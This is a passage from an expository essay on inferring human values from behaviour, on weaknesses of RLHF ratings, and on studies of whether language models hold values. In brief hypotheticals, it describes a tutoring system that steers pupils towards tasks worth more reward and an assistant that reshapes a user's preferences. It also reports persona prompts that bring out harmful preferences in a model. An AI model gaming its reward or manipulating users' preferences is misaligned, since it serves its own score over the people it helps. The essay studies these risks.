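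Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since doubling every number or adding 10 to each doesn't change which option is best. The ambiguity about planners matters because the explanations disagree about what would be good for Ruth. If each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an AI that serves her cake could leave her as much as 2 units worse off than if it had served salad, since cake could be worth −1 and salad 1. Serving salad carries the same risk. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

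### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce one of the odd pairs, such as one whose planner ignores the reward. The odd pairs are therefore among the simplest.

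Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Ruth's ranking of fruits takes just as many bits to record in reverse order, and "she picks the lowest" is about as short as "she picks the highest". Dennett's test for a real pattern therefore can't settle whether Ruth is getting what she wants.

These results hold for any programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the odd ones, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

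A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. If Ruth's behaviour comes from a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour may well contain both. The reply was that the simplest way to predict people may not involve planners and rewards at all. The objection therefore depends on the assumption that people work this way, and the models of choice without inner values give some reason to doubt it. Even if the assumption is right, reversing both signs adds so little to the program's length that simplicity would barely count against the perverse version of Ruth.

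In practice nobody takes the perverse version seriously, because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as rational or which rewards are likely that can't come from observation alone. They infer that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. This gives them hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, could be enough to infer what people value.

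### Better methods, with assumptions

Recent formal work shows that inferring values from behaviour depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose. In a common model, people choose noisily, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's reward. If Ruth took cake over salad 90% of the time, the reward for cake would have to be higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The figure would be the same for a guest who hated cake but took it 90% of the time out of politeness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance can be fitted by some reward function in this model. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right. The paper's method uses a fixed convention to pick one reward function, but if the model is wrong about how people choose, that function may not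 be theirs.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that people already act almost optimally. They consider someone who is still learning, as Ruth was when she first explored her new town. They assume that the learner either comes to do about as well, on average, as the best fixed strategy, or gradually settles into an optimal version of the noisy model. They prove guarantees about the preferences inferred by some methods, and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This is more realistic, but it still assumes that the learner improves, so it would poorly fit someone who drifts into a bad habit.

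An AI also may not need the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, even when the data don't fully determine those rewards. It also reports successes in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar settings. In those applications, the system learns from expert drivers, and people agree much more about good driving than about how to live.

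### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an agent's inner workings can reveal what its behaviour doesn't. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may stay in because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. Both explanations fit her behaviour, though the reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read her program, we could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

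This works only if we know what each part of the program represents. A line labelled "chance of winning" is easy to interpret, but neurons have no labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes expected that it would not, unless there was also a way to convert the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. In a related discussion, a commenter asked what would happen if no part of an agent corresponded to its preferences, and only onlookers could calculate them from the parts. Ruth's rule for choosing flats is like this, since an onlooker can say that she prefers A to B although nothing in her head ranks the flats.

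For cake, brain data would probably narrow the choice a lot. Researchers could test whether a signal that changed with Ruth's appetite also affected what she took. If it did, that would count against the planner that ignores reward. If the same signal also reinforced her visits to the cake shop and came with pleasure when she ate, it would be perverse to call it dislike. We would still be assuming that wanting something normally goes with seeking and enjoying it, but few people would object to that.

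### One signal or many influences

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes that the brain computes a signal of this kind, which he calls valence, for every thought. If the thought "I'll open the window" has positive valence, the person is likely to open it, and if the valence is negative, she drops the idea. He says valence is closer to wanting than to liking. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he traces all valence to innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Learning then spreads valence to whatever tends to lead to good or bad things.

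The same thing can have different valences for a person depending on how they think about it. A man may like the idea of going to the gym when he thinks of it as keeping his New Year's resolution, but dislike it when he thinks of it as an hour in a cold, noisy room. An AI that read his valence signal would therefore also need to know what he was thinking about at the time.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the general idea some support in *On Valence*, where he reports that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms, and isn't simply a command to get more or less of an experience. If so, valence can be mistaken, and even when accurate, it represents something other than what Ruth stands for. The evidence for one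 final signal is also incomplete. Stimulation and lesion studies have found several regions that influence choice, and wanting can vary independently of both liking and the pursuit of goals.

A critic of a similar proposal granted that the brain plausibly compares options on a single scale, but denied that this scale is what people mean by "values". The critic argued that the word, like "taste", "intention" and "preference", describes people at a higher level than brain signals. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that valence is to desires and values as atoms are to bacteria, so someone could understand valence perfectly and still have most of desires and values left to explain.

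Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes that higher level in more detail. According to the theory, values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. Her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and she is then more likely to seek the friend's company when he is nearby. Both theories could be true, with shards raising or lowering the valence of a plan.

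If shard theory is right, an AI that had watched Ruth only with her friends might learn nothing about how she fills in her tax return. That fits the evidence that choices depend on context, but the theory is still vague. Commenters asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes, and one complained that most of the theory's true claims had appeared in earlier research. ErisApprentice (2024) adds in *Shard Theory* that it neglects top-down influences, which may make values less dependent on context. If Ruth can apply a general idea of honesty to a new situation, separate shards don't fully explain her conduct.

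### A craving and the wish to be rid of it

If neuroscientists had a complete and correctly labelled account of a smoker's brain, Byrnes would expect them to find positive valence for the thought of a cigarette and negative valence for the thought of craving one. Both states are real, and what the smoker does depends partly on which thought is on their mind. An AI helping the smoker would still have to decide which state to act on.

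Choosing the stronger state would often mean giving the smoker a cigarette. Choosing what he says he values has the opposite bias. Byrnes points out that when someone announces that he is going to quit, his immediate thought is mainly about saying so and how it will sound. People therefore express respectable aims more readily than they act on them, even when they are sincere. Byrnes is content to use "values" for what people say about themselves, and accepts that these values may have little influence on what they do.

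We might instead let a wish about a desire overrule the desire, which seems right for the smoker. But a young man in a strict religious community might be attracted to men and wish he weren't. His brain might contain the same arrangement as the smoker's, a strong desire and a wish to be rid of it, yet many people would say he'd be better off without the wish. They could point to differences between the cases, such as the harm smoking does, but the brain data can't show that those differences matter.

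Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The comparison fits the smoker's case better than Ruth's, because even a perfect brain scan would not settle whether the smoker's craving should count. Whether Ruth likes cake is a question of fact, and brain data can help answer it if we make a modest assumption.

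Armstrong has proposed a procedure for combining such conflicting states. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it collects a person's partial preferences, sorts them by level, and combines them from the top down, so that preferences about preferences come first. This order of priority is explicit, but someone still has to choose it, and it risks favouring the young man's wish.

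Byrnes doubts that reflection has a single end point, so letting people reflect until they settle the matter for themselves may not avoid imposing an answer. In mathematics, the axioms fix what follows from them, but when a person comes to like a new way of thinking, the change affects how she judges everything afterwards. The result may therefore depend on the order in which ideas occur to her, or she may go round in circles. A smoker who first thinks about self-control may end up endorsing his wish to quit, but the same man might have made peace with his craving if he had first thought about how short life is.

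## What to train an AI towards if preferences are partly constructed

Companies already train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements about which answers are better, without first settling whether the smoker's craving should count. If people partly construct their preferences when asked, those judgements may depend as much on the question as on the person, and developers may need to train towards something else.

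### Learning from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or score answers one at a time. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will favour. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

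Reward models usually rely on the same model of noisy choice as much of inverse reinforcement learning. If raters pick answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the reward for A must be higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. This difference is the same whether every rater slightly prefers A or three-quarters of them strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. It is also the same if nobody has a preference and raters tend to pick the answer on the left, where A was.

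Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgements of raters who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already argued that disagreement may reflect real differences in values, which averaging would hide. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the raters had preferences to report at all.

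### Ratings with and without a preference behind them

They divide ratings into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a collection of people's scores for AI systems' answers (unrelated to the Parkinson's survey of the same name). In each, one person scored exactly the same answer more than once.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
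| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

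Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified every greeting as a non-attitude. But a rater might have had reasons for scoring the same greeting differently, giving it 100 because it had no faults and 50 because it was nothing special.

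Across all of PRISM, in 20% of 683 pairs of very similar items, the same person gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart. But in about half of those pairs, the two answers weren't identical, so one may have deserved a better score. PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are, gives clearer evidence. For requests the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

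If such errors were random, they would tend to cancel out over many raters. But the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may partly explain these results, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering the ratings this way would improve a reward model.

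Most of this evidence concerns scores, but RLHF often uses comparisons. A rater whose scores drift from day to day could still reliably pick the better of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements of political neutrality, emotional support and harm.

They also accept that a constructed preference can be worth training on. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she may have a real but weak preference, but it matters why she sometimes chooses B. Suppose Ruth is rating two replies to a friend's bad novel, and prefers the frank one except when she has just been thinking about how much the friend needs encouragement. Her choices vary with things she cares about. If she instead preferred whichever reply came first, the model would be learning about the order of the replies.

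Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, and comparing a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. Developers could then give more weight to consistent raters. Repeating even a small set of questions would provide some information with little extra work. But consistency checks can't detect when raters are each consistent but mean different things by "helpful", such as "informative" and "comforting". They could also lead developers to discount people who are torn for good reasons and who may understand a hard question best.

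### Preferences that the system helps to form

Even perfect ratings would only record what people preferred at the time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the signal used in preference training is fixed when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cause some of that change and so help form the preferences they are trained to satisfy.

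One experiment cited as evidence, on 689,003 Facebook users, found that changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised. Neither experiment involved a chatbot or tracked anyone's deepest values, so they support the broader claim only indirectly. But it would be surprising if a system that people consult every day had no effect on what they want.

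In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed while the world changes. Kanwal and Tran instead make a person's preferences part of what changes:

(x<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub>, b<sub>t+1</sub>) ~ P( · | x<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>)

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ (theta) is the person's preferences and *b* is her beliefs. The system takes action *a*, and *m* is the way its designers have set up the interaction. In the formula, tomorrow's world, preferences and beliefs all depend on what the system does today. A writing assistant that aims to please Ruth could therefore succeed by learning her style or by gradually getting her used to its own.

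Kanwal and Tran would still let a system try to improve a person's life, but only within five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
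- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence caps the total difference between how Ruth's preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed under some baseline. Suppose the weight she gives to frankness in her emails would stay at 0.6 for three weeks without the assistant, but would be 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.4 with it. The weekly gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3. If the limit were 0.25, the designers would have to change the assistant.

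Nobody knows how to measure such a weight, and *Constructive Alignment* reports no experiments. The constraints also depend on each other. A system that changed Ruth enough could ensure she endorsed the result, so the second constraint offers little protection without the third. The third depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran admit that leaving people alone is a poor baseline for someone who is already addicted. They describe an alternative rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, but often few other policies would.

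The framework also needs θ to represent an actual preference. If Chater is right that people improvise their preferences, a system that estimated Ruth's θ would be estimating how she tends to improvise. That could still be useful, but it would be harder to say that the system had respected her preference rather than merely predicted her answer.

### Norms, principles and deliberation

Other possible targets rely less on what any one person privately wants. Each still assumes something about values.

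| Target | What it assumes | What goes wrong if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | People have preferences that ratings can report | The model learns the effects of wording, layout and mood |
| Norms for a role | People share standards for doing the job well | The model follows the standards of whoever wrote the raters' instructions |
| Written principles | Words can capture most of what people value | The model keeps to the text and misses what nobody wrote down |
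| Judgements after deliberation | Reflection leads to a stable result | The result depends on who spoke first and how someone ran the discussion |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for training an AI towards the norms for its role. It points out that developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than how much they personally want it. The raters judge whether the answer is good of its kind, as someone at a dog show can pick the best poodle without wanting one. On this view, RLHF never really trained models on preferences. This also weakens the objection that raters may have no real attitudes to report, because a rater can recognise a good greeting without caring about greetings. But a rater who scores the same greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another isn't applying a stable standard either.

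Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training a general-purpose assistant towards the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it may not know what a person wants. If Ruth can't decide between two careers, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is better. This is an advantage if she has no ranking yet, because a system that had to maximise a reward would have to invent one.

They also explain why giving the system a different reward for each task wouldn't be enough. Suppose a tutoring system gets 1 unit of reward for each spelling question it handles and half a unit for each essay. If it maximises its total reward over the year, it can increase that total by steering pupils towards spelling.

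A good assistant still has to estimate a person's values, because it is supposed to put them ahead of a passing request. With the smoker, it therefore faces the same choice as before. The norms may also be bad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that social norms can be oppressive, and say that society will have to decide together what a good assistant is.

Developers can also write their standards down, as Anthropic has done in a constitution for its Claude models. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. People can read a list of principles and argue about it, which they can't easily do with the numbers in a reward model. The approach would work best if Millidge is right that values are largely concepts people learn through language. If much of Ruth's honesty consists of reactions she has never put into words,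 a model trained on a principle such as "be honest" will handle white lies according to whatever else it has learned. Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt written principles, because people's approval of a principle may depend on its phrasing.

Deliberation might help with this, because it would give people time to notice when a phrase had misled them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest it could settle attitudes that are real but unformed. But people who gave reasons for opinions they had never held came to hold them more firmly, so discussion can produce a conviction as well as reveal one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that better information can correct a preference based on a mistake, but can't help us decide what to do when someone's values change and neither the old nor the new ones are better informed.

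Developers can defend deliberation without assuming that it uncovers values people already held. A jury's verdict doesn't exist before the jury meets, and people accept it because the procedure was fair. Developers could treat the judgements of a citizens' panel the same way. They would then have to defend how the members were chosen and what information they received, and could no longer claim to have found out what people valued all along.

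### Do language models have values?

Researchers now ask the same questions about language models that philosophers ask about Ruth. The models are easier to study in some ways, because researchers can read and alter every number inside them and repeat a question many times from a fresh start, but researchers still have to work out what the numbers represent.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

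P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models increasingly well. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, some of them alarming. By their calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. That suggests developers can change a model's choices,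 but a simulated assembly is weak evidence of what real citizens would decide.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries when it had to choose, but answered "no preference" every time that option was available. In tests of five models, reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than a typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask.

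The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o had no preference. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas the earlier study calculated exchange rates, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if Ruth insisted that all lives were equal and showed a slight bias only when forced to choose, few people would call that bias her values.

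Wording can matter even more than this. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 82 models faced a choice between their own interest and their group's. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

A ranking can also be consistent without influencing anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found rankings in seven models that predicted 94% of new choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one only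 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The rankings failed this version of the transfer test. Outcomes do seem to matter in some cases, since the models did worse work when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful. Measurements may predict behaviour better when they resemble it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

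Examining a model's internal states might settle what questioning it can't, but these readings also need careful interpretation. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a model's internal states show which of two replies a person preferred. The paper's first version reported 95.2% accuracy, but when Kirin measured again on the same model and data, accuracy was about 65%, and a simpler linear reading got about 61%. Kirin also points out that a linear reading can't show whether the model gives each reply a value or only compares them, because scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each and subtracting. Neuroscientists have similar difficulty separating values from comparisons in the orbitofrontal cortex.

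Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further by intervening. They had two models choose between tasks and found a direction in each model's internal activity that tracked its preferences. On tasks not used to find it, the direction's correlation with preferences was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, they pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task against it. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. A push in a random direction had no effect.

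So, at least in Gemma, the signal passes the readout and intervention tests more cleanly than anything researchers have found in a brain. But the values it represents change with the character Gemma plays. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the same direction. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the usual assistant's, yet a readout trained only on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Although weak, this prediction suggests that different characters share some of the mechanism for marking what they favour.

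Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters the models play, like the preferences an actor keeps whatever his role, and found no clear sign of one. If there isn't one, training the usual assistant to favour honesty may shape only that character, and a prompt that calls up another could bring out different preferences.
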